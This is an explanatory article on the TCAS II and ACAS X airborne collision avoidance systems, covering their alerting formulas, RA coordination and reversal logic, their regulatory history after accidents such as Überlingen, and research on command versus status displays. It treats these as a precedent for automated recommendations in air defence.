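# TCAS resolution advisories as a precedent for time-critical automated command displays

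## Collision avoidance, air defence and the question they share

Airliners carry TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, to prevent mid-air collisions. It tracks nearby aircraft, and if it calculates that one will come dangerously close within about half a minute, it gives the pilots a spoken and displayed instruction on vertical speed, such as "climb, climb". The name for this kind of system in international standards is ACAS II (Airborne Collision Avoidance System); TCAS II is the equipment itself.

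Pilots also take instructions from air traffic controllers, which can conflict with those from TCAS II. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany after one crew obeyed a controller's instruction to descend while TCAS II was instructing them to climb, and 71 people died. Aviation rules now require pilots to follow TCAS II when the two conflict.

Air defence poses a similar problem. A computer recommends firing or not firing at an aircraft on a radar screen, a person has seconds to respond, and the armed force must decide in advance whether that person may disagree. Aviation already has a written rule for such a choice, so it is a natural place to look for guidance. How much guidance the rule gives depends on things it doesn't cover, such as how TCAS II arrives at its commands and how often they are right.

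### Separation and transponders

On most flights TCAS II issues no instruction, because controllers have kept the aircraft well apart. The usual spacing is three to five miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, according to *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007), an account from Lincoln Laboratory, which developed the system's surveillance. Traffic follows airways at segregated altitudes, so controllers can see conflicts coming early. They give each crew a clearance, which is permission to fly assigned headings and altitudes, on the assumption that other crews will keep to theirs. A pilot who suddenly climbs out of an assigned altitude may therefore avoid one conflict but create another.

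Controllers get much of their information about air traffic from transponders, which are aircraft radios that reply when they receive an interrogation signal. Ground radars interrogate on 1030 MHz and transponders reply on 1090 MHz. A basic transponder returns only a code. Others add the aircraft's altitude, and the more modern type, called Mode S, also has a unique address, so an interrogator can single out one aircraft and exchange data with it.

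TCAS II uses the same transponders. It sends interrogations from antennas on the aircraft, about once a second for close traffic, and nearby transponders reply as they would to a ground radar. The signal's round-trip time gives the range, a directional antenna gives a rough bearing, and the reply contains the altitude. From a series of replies, the computer estimates how many seconds remain until the two aircraft reach their closest point of approach.

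No step in this depends on the ground, by design. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains in its introductory booklet on TCAS II version 7.1 that the system was meant as a last resort for when the separation service fails. A backup that took its data from the controller's radar, or assumed that the controller's instructions were sound, could fail along with that service. TCAS II also has better data for the last seconds. The FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024), an advisory circular for airlines, describes the system's altitude information as more current and finer-grained than what controllers see on their screens.

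A drawback of TCAS II's independence is that it takes no account of the clearance or of what the pilots intend to do next, as SKYbrary's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)* (2025), an article in an online aviation-safety library, points out. In general, the controller learns of a TCAS II instruction only when a pilot reports it, although some states now send the information to the ground automatically. For some seconds, a crew can therefore be receiving instructions from both TCAS II and a controller who does not know that TCAS II has issued one.

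TCAS II also depends on the other aircraft having a working transponder, and gives no protection without one. In September 2006 a Boeing 737 and an Embraer business jet, both carrying TCAS II, collided over Brazil while flying in opposite directions at the same altitude, and all 154 people on the Boeing died. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2021) reports that the Embraer's transponder had stopped operating without its crew knowing.

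### One encounter in seconds

If somebody's altitude mistake has two airliners flying towards each other at 33,000 feet, each at 480 knots, they are closing at 16 nautical miles a minute.

The two aircraft are almost 13 miles apart, 48 seconds from their closest point of approach, when TCAS II issues a traffic advisory (TA). The crew hear "traffic, traffic", and the other aircraft's symbol on the traffic display turns into a solid amber circle. One pilot keeps flying and prepares for a possible instruction, while the other reads out the traffic's position and helps to look for it. The FAA circular advises crews not to leave their clearance because of a TA alone or adjust the flight path in anticipation of an instruction. One reason is that the display's bearings are inaccurate, so an aircraft converging at a right angle can appear to be converging at 45 degrees.

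At thirty-five seconds, with a little over nine miles to go, the two TCAS II units issue resolution advisories, or RAs. One crew hears "climb, climb" and the other "descend, descend", because the units have exchanged messages through their Mode S transponders to choose opposite directions, a process called coordination. The amber circle becomes a red square, and the instruments mark the vertical speed to fly in green and the speeds to avoid in red.

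The pilots should have begun to respond by thirty seconds before the aircraft pass, since the system's calculations allow them five seconds to react. A typical RA calls for 1,500 feet a minute. An aircraft that reaches that rate at the expected acceleration, and holds it, moves about 700 feet up or down by the time the two pass. If both crews did so in opposite directions, they would pass about 1,400 feet apart. That is more than they need, since SKYbrary gives the aim of an RA as 300 to 700 feet of vertical spacing, which is enough to avoid a collision but less than the 1,000 feet a controller would normally provide. If the aircraft gain enough spacing before they pass, TCAS II weakens the instruction to "level off, level off", which according to the FAA circular keeps them close to their original altitude. Once the aircraft are moving apart, the crew hear "clear of conflict". They report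 their departure from the clearance to the controller as soon as practicable.

These are the longest warnings TCAS II normally gives. Warning times are shorter nearer the ground, as little as 20 seconds for a TA and 15 for an RA, and TCAS II issues no RAs below about 1,000 feet. In some encounters, mostly those in which the aircraft are closing fast vertically, it issues an RA without a TA first.

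Some RAs require no change of path. SKYbrary's *ACAS Resolution and Traffic Advisories* (2025) defines an RA as either a manoeuvre to provide separation or a restriction to preserve existing separation. A crew in level flight may only have to refrain from descending.

A traffic advisory (TA) is advisory, as its name suggests. A resolution advisory (RA) also has the form of a recommendation, but the FAA circular says that crews should comply with it immediately, "the nomenclature 'advisory' notwithstanding," and ranks it above any controller's instruction. Pilots may refuse only on narrow grounds, chiefly that compliance would endanger the aircraft.

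A command display shows the operator what action to take, while a status display shows the situation and the operator must work out the action. In the example cockpit, the RA display with its green band was a command display, and the traffic display with its symbols was a status display. Even with the RA display, the pilot normally disconnects the autopilot and flies the manoeuvre by hand, though some newer autopilots can carry out an RA themselves.

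### How TCAS II became compulsory

On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. The pilots had not seen each other. The accident pushed airlines and authorities to look for a device that would work when separation failed, but none entered regular service for more than thirty years.

The FAA booklet describes the obstacles, which were largely practical. Designs of the late 1950s and early 1960s had no reliable radio link between the two aircraft, so they could not rule out both dodging in the same direction. Prototypes of the late 1960s and early 1970s worked in staged encounters, but the FAA and the airlines concluded that around busy airports they would produce so many unnecessary alarms that crews would stop believing them. They also protected an aircraft only against others with the same equipment, so the first airline to buy it would have gained little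 protection. The solution, in the mid-1970s, was to use the transponders that airliners and many smaller aircraft already had.

Two more accidents sped up the work. In 1978 an airliner and a light aircraft collided over San Diego, killing 144 people, and in 1981 the FAA decided to develop TCAS. After a similar collision killed 82 people over Cerritos, California, in 1986, Congress made TCAS compulsory.

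Airlines tested TCAS in flight before it became mandatory. In 1982 Piedmont Airlines flew a prototype for about 900 hours on scheduled services, with the displays hidden from the pilots while observers recorded what the system would have instructed. In 1987 it flew an improved version for about 1,200 hours, and this time the pilots could see the displays and were free to act on them. United and Northwest later added some 4,500 hours with equipment close to the production standard. Changes continued after the requirement came in, partly because the early versions issued too many nuisance alerts.

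The US requirement to carry TCAS took effect on 30 December 1993 for turbine-engined airliners with more than 30 passenger seats. Europe followed on 1 January 2000 with a rule for aircraft above 15,000 kg or with more than 30 seats, and lowered the limits to 5,700 kg and 19 seats in 2005. According to EUROCONTROL, which gives these dates, a 1996 collision over Charkhi Dadri, India, led to a worldwide requirement. The collision killed 349 people, and neither aircraft had TCAS or was required to carry it. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, made the equipment compulsory worldwide from 2003. The European rule had been in force for two and a half years at the time of the Überlingen collision.

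Europe still uses the 2005 size limits, but airlines may now meet the requirement with either TCAS II version 7.1 or a newer system, ACAS Xa (European Union, 2025). ACAS Xa belongs to the ACAS X family, which a review by Katz (2025) treats as the successor to TCAS.

The safety record alone does not show how much TCAS II reduced the risk of mid-air collision. By the mid-2000s, jet transport had about one mid-air collision per 100 million flight hours, a tenth of the 1970 rate, even though flying had more than quadrupled. But the first commercial units flew only in 1990, two decades into that period, and Kuchar and Drumm credit better surveillance and operating procedures in general. Measuring the contribution of TCAS II requires comparing collision risk with and without the system.

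### The operator at an air-defence screen

An air-defence operator at a console on a warship or beside a missile battery works mostly from tracks, the symbols a computer draws for objects the radar is following, each with its height, speed and heading. The operator's hardest job is often to identify the object. A military aircraft's transponder returns a coded reply to a friendly interrogator, and an airliner's replies to a civil one, but an aircraft that doesn't reply may be hostile, or it may be a friendly one whose transponder is off, faulty or set to the wrong code. Meanwhile it is getting closer, and at some point it will be too late to intercept it. The computer compares the track with stored criteria, such as speed and whether the object is keeping to a known air corridor, then displays a classification and perhaps an engagement recommendation, which is advice to fire or not to fire.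 The operator may have less than a minute to decide whether to accept it. In some modes the weapon does not fire until the operator approves, and in an automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it.

The pilot and the air defence operator are in a similar position. Each receives the result of a calculation that they have no time to repeat. Each may also have other information, such as a controller's message or a glimpse through the windscreen for the pilot, or a radio report for the operator, and may have reason to think the calculation left it out. Both cases raise the question of when a person should be required to follow the machine's instructions.

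One possible answer is that the person decides, treats the computer's output as one piece of evidence among several, and can reject it for any reason that seems good at the time. Another is that the person must carry out the action the computer chooses, except where the rules specify otherwise beforehand, and must justify any disobedience afterwards. The remaining possibility is that the machine acts, with a person at most watching and able to interrupt.

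A single system can combine all three, as an airliner can within one encounter. The crew decide where to look after a traffic advisory, but they must fly the resolution advisory that follows. On some aircraft the autopilot flies it for them.

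## How TCAS works out a command to climb or descend

To calculate the RA that a crew must fly, TCAS uses the distance to the other aircraft, the rate at which that distance is shrinking, and the altitudes and vertical speeds of both aircraft. The main steps are simple enough to do on a pocket calculator. The FAA booklet describes them, and the technical standard covers a long list of special cases. Engineers added many of these cases over the years as they found encounters that the simpler rules handled badly.

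### From radio replies to a time

TCAS II builds a track for each nearby aircraft from successive transponder replies. The change in range between replies gives the closing speed, and the change in reported altitude gives the other aircraft's vertical speed. Altitude reports come in steps of 25 or 100 feet. An aircraft climbing at 1,500 feet a minute takes four seconds to cover 100 feet, so with 100-foot steps the estimated vertical speed lags behind the true one. Bearings are too inaccurate to support an instruction to turn, so every RA is vertical. According to EUROCONTROL, a unit can issue an RA against an aircraft even when it has no bearing for it.

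The main threshold for an alert is a time, an idea that the FAA credits to John S. Morrell of the Bendix company. A fixed distance would give very uneven warnings. Two aircraft five miles apart and closing head-on at 960 knots meet in 19 seconds, but if one is overtaking the other at 100 knots they have three minutes. Engineers call the time to the closest point of approach tau, and calculate it as

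tau (seconds) = 3,600 × range (nautical miles) ÷ closing speed (knots)

This is exact only if the two aircraft are heading straight for each other at constant speed. In other encounters it is an approximation.

The simple formula gives poor protection when the closing speed is low. If one airliner drifts towards another at 20 knots, tau does not fall to 35 seconds until they are 0.19 nautical miles apart, or about 1,200 feet. A small turn by either crew could then bring them together in far less than 35 seconds. TCAS II therefore uses a modified version, which engineers usually write as

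modified tau = 3,600 × (range² − DMOD²) ÷ (range × closing speed)

DMOD is a fixed distance for each altitude band. When the range shrinks to DMOD, the top line is zero and the time test is met, however slowly the aircraft are closing. At cruising altitude the DMOD for an RA is 1.10 nautical miles, so the two airliners closing at 20 knots would meet the test at 1.2 miles.

The correction hardly matters for aircraft that are far apart and closing fast. When TCAS II issued the RAs over Überlingen, the aircraft were 7.11 nautical miles apart and closing at about 710 knots. The simple formula gives 3,600 × 7.11 ÷ 710 = 36 seconds, and the modified formula gives 3,600 × (50.55 − 1.21) ÷ (7.11 × 710) = 35.2 seconds. The threshold for an RA at that altitude is 35 seconds. The modified result is 0.2 seconds above the threshold, which is within the rounding of the closing speed, since 714 knots would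 give 35 seconds.

### The vertical test and the thresholds

Two aircraft can be closing fast and still be in no danger, if one will pass several thousand feet above the other. TCAS II therefore applies a second test to altitude, with a matching formula:

vertical tau (seconds) = 60 × altitude difference (feet) ÷ vertical closing speed (feet per minute)

This formula also fails when the vertical closing speed is low, as it is for two aircraft flying level 300 feet apart in altitude, so TCAS adds a fixed altitude limit. It issues an RA only if the range test is met and either the aircraft will soon be at the same altitude or the difference between their altitudes is already within the limit.

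The thresholds depend on the aircraft's own altitude. Longer warning times give more protection but cause more unnecessary alerts, especially near airports, where aircraft routinely fly closer together. The table gives the FAA's values for version 7.1. The last column, ALIM, is the vertical spacing that an RA aims to achieve at the closest point of approach.

| Own altitude (feet) | Time for a TA (s) | Time for an RA (s) | DMOD for an RA (nautical miles) | Altitude limit for an RA (feet) | ALIM (feet) |
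|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 | 20 | no RA | – | – | – |
| 1,000–2,350 | 25 | 15 | 0.20 | 600 | 300 |
| 2,350–5,000 | 30 | 20 | 0.35 | 600 | 300 |
| 5,000–10,000 | 40 | 25 | 0.55 | 600 | 350 |
| 10,000–20,000 | 45 | 30 | 0.80 | 600 | 400 |
| 20,000–42,000 | 48 | 35 | 1.10 | 700 | 600 |
| Above 42,000 | 48 | 35 | 1.10 | 800 | 700 |

The lowest two bands are heights above the ground, and the rest are barometric altitudes. TAs have wider altitude limits, 850 feet in every band except the highest, where the limit is 1,200 feet. The 850-foot limit lets two level aircraft pass at the normal 1,000-foot spacing without an alert.

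An aircraft that is climbing or descending can trigger an RA even when it is about to level off safely. Suppose an airliner is climbing at 3,000 feet a minute and its crew intend to level off 1,000 feet below another aircraft. When it is still 1,700 feet below, the vertical tau is 34 seconds. If the range tau is also below 35 seconds, the encounter qualifies for an RA. TCAS II has no access to the clearance, so it can only project the climb forward. Version 7.0 reduced the number of such RAs by letting the unit on the level aircraft delay its RA briefly in case the climbing aircraft levels off. It also introduced a filter that uses range and bearing to suppress RAs against aircraft that will pass well to one side.

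### Choosing the sense and the strength

Once another aircraft passes both tests, TCAS II must choose an upward or downward sense for the advisory. It projects the other aircraft's path to the closest point of approach and calculates where its own aircraft would be at that time if the crew climbed and if they descended.

That calculation needs an assumption about the crew. Besides a reaction within five seconds, the designers assumed that the pilot accelerates at 0.25 g (a quarter of the acceleration of gravity) and holds 1,500 feet a minute, which is 25 feet a second. For an aircraft that starts in level flight, this gives

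height gained or lost (feet) = 25 × (seconds to closest approach − 5) − 39

The 39 feet account for the time the aircraft takes to reach its new vertical speed. With 35 seconds to go, the formula gives 711 feet. With 15 seconds to go, the threshold in the lowest altitude band, it gives 211. Each additional second of delay reduces the distance by 25 feet. If the pilot took ten seconds to react instead of five, the aircraft in the low-altitude encounter would move 86 feet, less than half the calculated distance.

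TCAS II usually chooses the sense, climb or descend, that gives the greater vertical spacing. However, it avoids taking the aircraft through the other's altitude if the opposite sense gives enough spacing, because a crew may think that a crossing RA is sending them towards the traffic. Suppose your aircraft is level at 33,000 feet and the other is above you, descending, and projected to be 100 feet below you at the closest point of approach in 35 seconds. Climbing would put you 811 feet above it, but you would cross its altitude. Descending would put you 611 feet below it without crossing. TCAS II instructs you to descend, because 611 feet is more than the required 600. If the other aircraft were projected to be 200 feet below you, descending would give only 511 feet, so the instruction would be "climb, crossing climb".

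TCAS II then chooses the strength of the RA, which is how large a change of vertical speed to require. It changes the existing flight path as little as possible while still achieving ALIM. A crew already climbing away from the traffic may need only to keep climbing, and a crew climbing towards it may need only to stop climbing. When two equipped aircraft were converging vertically, one climbing and one descending, version 6.04a might tell the climbing crew to descend. According to the FAA, pilots did not follow most RAs that reversed their direction of flight in this way, so the designers changed the logic in version 7.0. If the aircraft are still well apart in altitude, the first RA now only limits their vertical speed, and a stronger one follows if either crew does not respond.

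TCAS repeats the calculation every second while the RA lasts. If the projected spacing becomes too small, for example because the other aircraft has steepened its descent, the RA can strengthen from "descend, descend" to "increase descent, increase descent", which calls for 2,500 feet a minute. For these later instructions, the designers assumed a quicker response, within 2.5 seconds and at 0.35 g. The RA weakens to "level off, level off" if the aircraft reach ALIM before they pass each other.

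TCAS can announce "clear of conflict" before the aircraft start to move apart, if the filter for horizontal distance shows that they will pass with enough room. But EUROCONTROL warns that an RA can disappear with no announcement, for instance because the unit has lost track of the other aircraft, and a risk of collision may then remain.

### How two units choose opposite senses

When two TCAS II units coordinate, one usually declares a threat slightly before the other. It chooses a sense, upward or downward, from the geometry of the encounter, as it would against an aircraft without TCAS II. If it chooses upward, it sends the other unit a message ruling out an upward sense. When the second unit's own tests are met, it checks for such a message before choosing, finds one, and selects downward. It chooses the strength of its RA independently. Both units repeat their messages once a second while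 the RA lasts.

Occasionally both units detect the threat at the same moment and, because neither has yet received a message, choose the same sense. The unit with the higher Mode S address, a 24-bit number assigned to each aircraft, then changes its sense, and the other keeps its own. Earlier versions could delay the display for three seconds, but version 7.0 removed the delay (Chludzinski, 2009, *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1*). The crew of the aircraft with the higher address can therefore receive an RA and, immediately afterwards, its opposite.

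Coordination determines which RAs the units issue, but not whether the crews follow them. Suppose two aircraft are level at the same altitude, and one crew receive a climb RA and the other a descend RA with 35 seconds to go. If both comply, they pass 1,422 feet apart by the formula above. If the crew with the descend RA ignore it and stay level, the aircraft pass 711 feet apart, which is still more than ALIM. But if that crew climb at the same rate and the same moment as the other aircraft, the spacing is zero, whereas it would have been 711 feet if the crew with the climb RA had stayed level.

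Each crew's protection therefore depends partly on the other crew's compliance. The first unit's message limits the second unit to one direction, which is safe only if the first crew follow their own RA. A crew who reject their RA because they have better information about the traffic may be right about where the other aircraft is now, but they cannot easily tell where it will be in twenty seconds, because its crew are probably obeying an RA chosen to complement the one they rejected.

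### When the chosen sense stops working

A reversal replaces an RA with one of the opposite sense, and is announced as "descend, descend NOW" or "climb, climb NOW". Early versions of TCAS II could reverse an RA only against aircraft without TCAS II. Once two equipped aircraft had agreed on their senses, version 6.04a did not change them, because the designers had assumed that pilots would follow their RAs. Chludzinski writes that this assumption "turned out to be false". Version 7.0, whose standard dates from 1997, allowed reversals between equipped aircraft to protect against a crew not responding.

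These reversals were subject to several conditions, of which four matter here:

1. The existing RA was no longer going to produce enough vertical spacing.
2. The unit with the lower Mode S address started the reversal. The other unit could change sense only in response.
3. The units had not already made a reversal of this kind in the same encounter.
4. The aircraft were not converging in altitude within 100 feet of each other.

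The last condition left a gap in the protection. If one crew obey an RA to descend while the other crew descend against theirs, the two aircraft can stay within 100 feet of each other in altitude all the way down. Engineers call this a vertical chase. It is among the most dangerous results of disobeying an RA, and version 7.0 did not issue a reversal when it happened. The address rule could also prevent a reversal, since the complying crew might be in the aircraft whose unit was not allowed to start one.

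Engineers had warnings of this problem before the Überlingen collision, which ended a vertical chase of this kind. Chludzinski records that a Lincoln Laboratory evaluation published in December 1999 raised concerns about the new reversal logic, too late to change version 7.0. A European monitoring project described the problem in an April 2000 working paper. In the United States, monitoring had stopped after version 7.0 came out, and the committee responsible for the standard was dissolved in 2001. EUROCONTROL reports that eight more encounters of this kind occurred in European airspace in the five years after the collision.

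Version 7.1 corrected the logic. The unit now compares its own aircraft's vertical speed with the RA. If the crew are not complying, its projections use the actual vertical speed instead of the commanded one. When it detects a vertical chase, the complying crew receive a reversal, and the other crew's RA changes to match what they are already doing, for example to "maintain vertical speed, maintain". A special provision overrides the address rule here. Similar logic covers encounters with aircraft that have no TCAS II.

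TCAS cannot issue a reversal of this kind until ten seconds after the first RA, so that the crew have a fair chance to respond. It also cannot issue one in the last four seconds before the closest point of approach, when a reversal would add little spacing. Suppose two aircraft are descending together at 1,500 feet a minute and one receives a reversal to climb at that rate, which its crew begin to follow after 2.5 seconds, at 0.35 g. The reversal gains about 1,000 feet of spacing if it comes 25 seconds before the closest point of approach, but only about 13 feet if it comes four seconds before.

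At cruising altitude, where an RA comes about 35 seconds before closest approach, the two limits leave about 21 seconds in which a reversal is possible. In the lowest altitude band, where an RA comes 15 seconds before closest approach, they leave about one second. The engineers tried to improve this at low altitude by checking compliance sooner, eight to ten seconds after the first RA. According to Chludzinski, the change helped in some simulated encounters but caused problems in significantly more, and they dropped it.

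Lincoln Laboratory compared versions 7.0 and 7.1 on about 8.4 million simulated encounters between pairs of aircraft, generated by an FAA research centre. The simulation started from patterns in radar recordings of US traffic, then extended the speeds and accelerations somewhat beyond typical values and timed the manoeuvres to be as difficult as possible for TCAS II. An encounter counted as a failure if the aircraft passed less than 100 feet apart vertically. Chludzinski's report mainly covers the encounters in which only one version failed.

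| Simulated encounters | Failures that version 7.1 removed | Failures that version 7.1 added |
|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft equipped, one pilot ignores the RA | 648 | 40 |
| Only one aircraft equipped | 223 | 18 |
| Both aircraft equipped, both pilots comply | 0 | 23 |

The last row shows that the correction in version 7.1 made the system slightly worse when both crews responded correctly. In 21 of the 23 new failures, the aircraft would have passed safely if neither had carried TCAS II. Most of these encounters began with an aircraft climbing or descending at 5,000 feet a minute. An aircraft moving that fast takes time to change direction, so its crew can appear to be disobeying for a few seconds, which led to unnecessary reversals. Nearly all involved equipment that reported altitude in 100-foot steps, and Chludzinski expected the combination of such equipment and such high vertical speeds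 to be rare. The developers accepted the new failures because they considered the large improvement in encounters where a crew disobeyed to be worth a small loss elsewhere.

The encounters were chosen to make the system fail, so these figures are not rates for real flights. They also include the effect of another change in version 7.1, which replaced "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off". A more serious limitation is that the simulated pilots either complied perfectly or ignored the RA. None manoeuvred against it as the crew did over Überlingen. An aircraft that ignores its RA while already descending can produce the same chase, so the test is relevant to manoeuvres against an RA but does not measure their effect directly.

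Installing the fix took much longer than diagnosing the problem. The standard for version 7.1 appeared in June 2008. Europe required the new version on new aircraft from March 2012 and on all aircraft covered by its rules from December 2015, more than thirteen years after the collision.

### ACAS X

The history of the reversal logic shows how hard TCAS II is to improve. Chludzinski describes a complex set of rules in which a fix for one type of encounter often makes another worse. For the ACAS X family, which the FAA has funded since 2009, engineers instead specify how aircraft tend to move and how bad each outcome would be, and a computer works out the best instruction for each situation in advance.

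The method is called dynamic programming. The designers give a cost to each undesirable event, with a very high cost for a collision and much lower ones for an alert, a reversal or a crossing of altitudes. The computer starts at the closest point of approach and works backwards one step at a time. For each combination of positions and speeds, it calculates the cost of every possible action as

cost of an action = its immediate cost + the average cost of the situations it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities

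and stores the results in a table. The cheapest action may be to issue no instruction.

To illustrate the balance with invented numbers, suppose a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an alert a penalty of 5. If the chance of collision is 0.1 per cent without an alert and 0.01 per cent with a climb RA, the average penalty is 10 without the RA and 1 + 5 = 6 with it, so the system issues the RA. If the chances are 0.04 and 0.004 per cent, the average penalties are 4 and 5.4, so the system does not issue the RA, although it would have reduced the risk. Designers of TCAS II made the same kind of trade-off when they set the thresholds in the table above. Designers of ACAS X make it by setting the penalties, and the system has no fixed warning times.

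About once a second, an ACAS X unit estimates the probable positions and velocities of the aircraft, allowing for sensor errors, and uses these probabilities to look up the best action in a precomputed table. ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, still interrogates transponders but can also use the satellite-derived positions that aircraft broadcast. It gives pilots much the same vertical instructions as TCAS II. It also coordinates with TCAS II, and the aircraft with the lower Mode S address still has priority, so airlines can introduce it gradually.

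The ACAS X method removes many hand-written rules, but it makes single decisions harder to explain. An engineer can usually trace a TCAS II RA to the threshold that the encounter crossed. ACAS X chooses an advisory because its stored number is lower than those of the alternatives, and these numbers depend on the penalties and the model of aircraft movement that the designers chose.

ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV Introduction of ACAS Xa Xo* made ACAS Xa acceptable under international standards from 3 November 2022. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) has let European airlines choose between ACAS Xa and version 7.1 since March 2025. In April 2025, however, EUROCONTROL reported that some components still needed approval and that it was unclear when the first aircraft would fly with ACAS Xa in Europe. At least 25,000 aircraft worldwide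 carried TCAS II at that time.

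## Displays that command and displays that inform

TCAS II and ACAS X give pilots a traffic picture, which is a status display, and a vertical speed instruction, which is a command display. Crews must act on the instruction at once but should not manoeuvre on the picture alone. This distinction draws on human-factors research.

### What makes a display a command

According to *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002), a command display differs from a status display in that the crew doesn't have to work out what to do once the problem is diagnosed.

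The word "command" describes what the display shows, not whether pilots are legally required to follow it. An airline could install a command display and leave its pilots free to ignore it. The duty to follow an RA comes from the operating rules.

A machine can also offer less than a status display, or more than a command:

| What the machine provides | What the person still has to do | Example |
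|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Find out what is happening and choose a response | The words "traffic, traffic" |
| Status display | Choose a response | The traffic display |
| Ranked options | Choose from a list of responses | Airports for a diversion, best first |
| Command display | Carry out the response, or refuse | "Climb, climb" and the green arc |
| Automatic action | Watch, and perhaps interrupt | An autopilot that flies the RA |

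The rules for using a display can make status information work as a command. On an air-defence screen, the label "hostile" describes the aircraft and leaves the operator to decide what to do. But if the unit's orders are to fire at every hostile track, the operator has no more to decide than if the label were "fire".

### The traffic picture and the vertical speed instruction

The traffic display maps nearby aircraft around the crew's own but does not indicate how the crew should respond to them. In the FAA booklet, the symbols are an amber circle for a TA, a red square for an RA, a filled diamond for an aircraft within six nautical miles and 1,200 feet, and a hollow diamond for other traffic. A number beside each symbol gives the other aircraft's relative altitude in hundreds of feet, and an arrow appears if it is climbing or descending at more than 500 feet a minute. A red square marked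 "−05" with an upward arrow is an aircraft 500 feet below and climbing.

The resolution advisory (RA) display is a command display. In many cockpits it is part of the vertical speed indicator. For a typical climb RA, a green arc covers climb rates of about 1,500 to 2,000 feet a minute, and the rates to avoid are red. The pilot raises the nose until the needle is in the green. Other cockpits show a nose angle to fly or avoid. The pilot can comply with either display without knowing where the traffic is. When TCAS II issues an RA without a bearing, the traffic display shows only a line of text such as "RA 4.5 +12", meaning 4.5 nautical miles away and 1,200 feet above.

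The traffic picture is a poor basis for a manoeuvre because it shows distance, while the danger depends on time. The US National Research Council's 1998 study of automation, *The Future of Air Traffic Control*, describes a simulator experiment in which pilots on parallel approaches failed to follow many resolution advisories. The experimenters attributed this to pilots judging separation by distance.

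The traffic display also omits facts that a safe manoeuvre depends on, including the other aircraft's clearance and the direction its TCAS II unit has chosen. It shows no altitude for aircraft whose transponders do not report one.

Manoeuvring by the traffic display affects controllers too. In the early years of TCAS II, some pilots used the display to keep their own spacing from other aircraft. The National Research Council regarded this as an implicit shift of control from the ground to the cockpit, and warned that it was likely to increase pilots' workload by giving them another display to watch and more decisions to make. Using the display this way is banned, but the report mentions an approved exception in which a crew over an ocean climbs behind another aircraft on the same track.

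Tuttell (1988), in *Human Factors Aspects of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, analysed the flights of eight airline crews in a Boeing 727 simulator at NASA. The crews knew that the traffic display was for information only and had been briefed not to manoeuvre in response to it, but they did so 14 times. One crew on approach saw an aircraft directly ahead and levelled off while it was still four miles away. They worked out from the display that it was flying in the same direction, then continued their descent behind it. Another crew stopped descending to avoid an aircraft 1,000 feet below, and had to tell the controller that they could not meet an altitude restriction.

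All 14 manoeuvres succeeded. Tuttell recommended standard procedures and more simulator practice, but wanted the training to allow for pilots' experience and judgement. The FAA's advice is stricter, and 14 successes are weak evidence against it, because manoeuvres based on poor information can work many times before one puts two aircraft on a collision course.

Pilots would still need a command even if they had better information about nearby traffic. The National Research Council points out that people are bad at watching for rare events and at predicting how the paths of aircraft with changing speeds will interact. It also notes that people who choose their own actions under stress tend to trade accuracy for speed. When TCAS issues an RA, it has made the prediction and chosen the action for them.

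### How colour and wording affect the response

TCAS II displays in the late 1980s showed only a red arc, so pilots had to choose a speed themselves that kept the needle out of the red. Tuttell compared this design with a red and green display and a green-only display. Thirty-six volunteer pilots, three-quarters of them military, each responded to 84 instrument displays on a computer screen, moving a mouse back to climb and forward to descend.

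| Display | Mean reaction time (seconds) | Wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| Red only | 1.19 | 27 |
| Red and green | 1.00 | 10 |
| Green only | 0.95 | 18 |

The gain in reaction time hardly matters, because an aircraft climbing at 1,500 feet a minute covers only about five feet in a fifth of a second. The errors are more serious, since a pilot who moves the wrong way reduces the vertical separation that the other crew is counting on. Seven of the 27 errors with the red-only display were manoeuvres made when the RA required no change of path. Several pilots preferred the red and green version because it showed them an area to avoid and a target. The test was much simpler than flying, with a stationary needle and no other work to do, but it supports the red and green combination that cockpits now use.

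The spoken words caused more serious trouble. Some RAs require a pilot only to climb or descend less steeply. Version 7.0 announced all of these as "adjust vertical speed, adjust". The correct response was always to reduce the vertical speed, but the announcement left out the direction, and the pilot had to read it from the arcs. A crew climbing at 2,000 feet a minute might receive a limit of 1,000 and need to lower the nose. Some pilots in this position increased their vertical speed instead, which brought them closer to the traffic. According to SKYbrary's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2022), monitoring of version 7.0 after its introduction in Europe in 2000 found many such cases.

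The phrase had confused pilots before. Tuttell's video recordings from the NASA simulator showed some crews puzzled by "adjust vertical speed", and he noted that it did not specify an increase or a decrease. Several captains told the pilot at the controls to "level off", although the display required only a slower descent. Version 6.04a, published in 1993, used the clearer "reduce climb" and "reduce descent", but version 7.0 replaced them with the ambiguous phrase. The FAA lists these announcements for the three versions:

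| Meaning of the RA | Version 6.04a | Version 7.0 | Version 7.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb less steeply | "Reduce climb, reduce climb" | "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" | "Level off, level off" |
| Descend less steeply | "Reduce descent, reduce descent" | "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" | "Level off, level off" |
| Keep the present climb or descent | "Monitor vertical speed" | "Maintain vertical speed, maintain" | "Maintain vertical speed, maintain" |
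| Spacing is now enough, so stop climbing or descending | "Monitor vertical speed" | "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" | "Level off, level off" |
| No change needed, but stay out of the red | "Monitor vertical speed, monitor vertical speed" | "Monitor vertical speed" | "Monitor vertical speed" |

In version 6.04a, "Monitor vertical speed" could mean either that the crew had to keep climbing or only that they had to avoid certain speeds. Version 7.0 corrected this ambiguity but introduced the other problem.

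Version 7.1 changed the instruction as well as the words. Earlier versions could limit the vertical speed to 500, 1,000 or 2,000 feet a minute, depending on the encounter. Now every RA to reduce vertical speed requires level flight. The FAA acknowledges that this is stronger than the encounter needs, but the engineers accepted it because its meaning is unmistakable. SKYbrary adds that pilots must level off promptly, without waiting for the next standard flight level.

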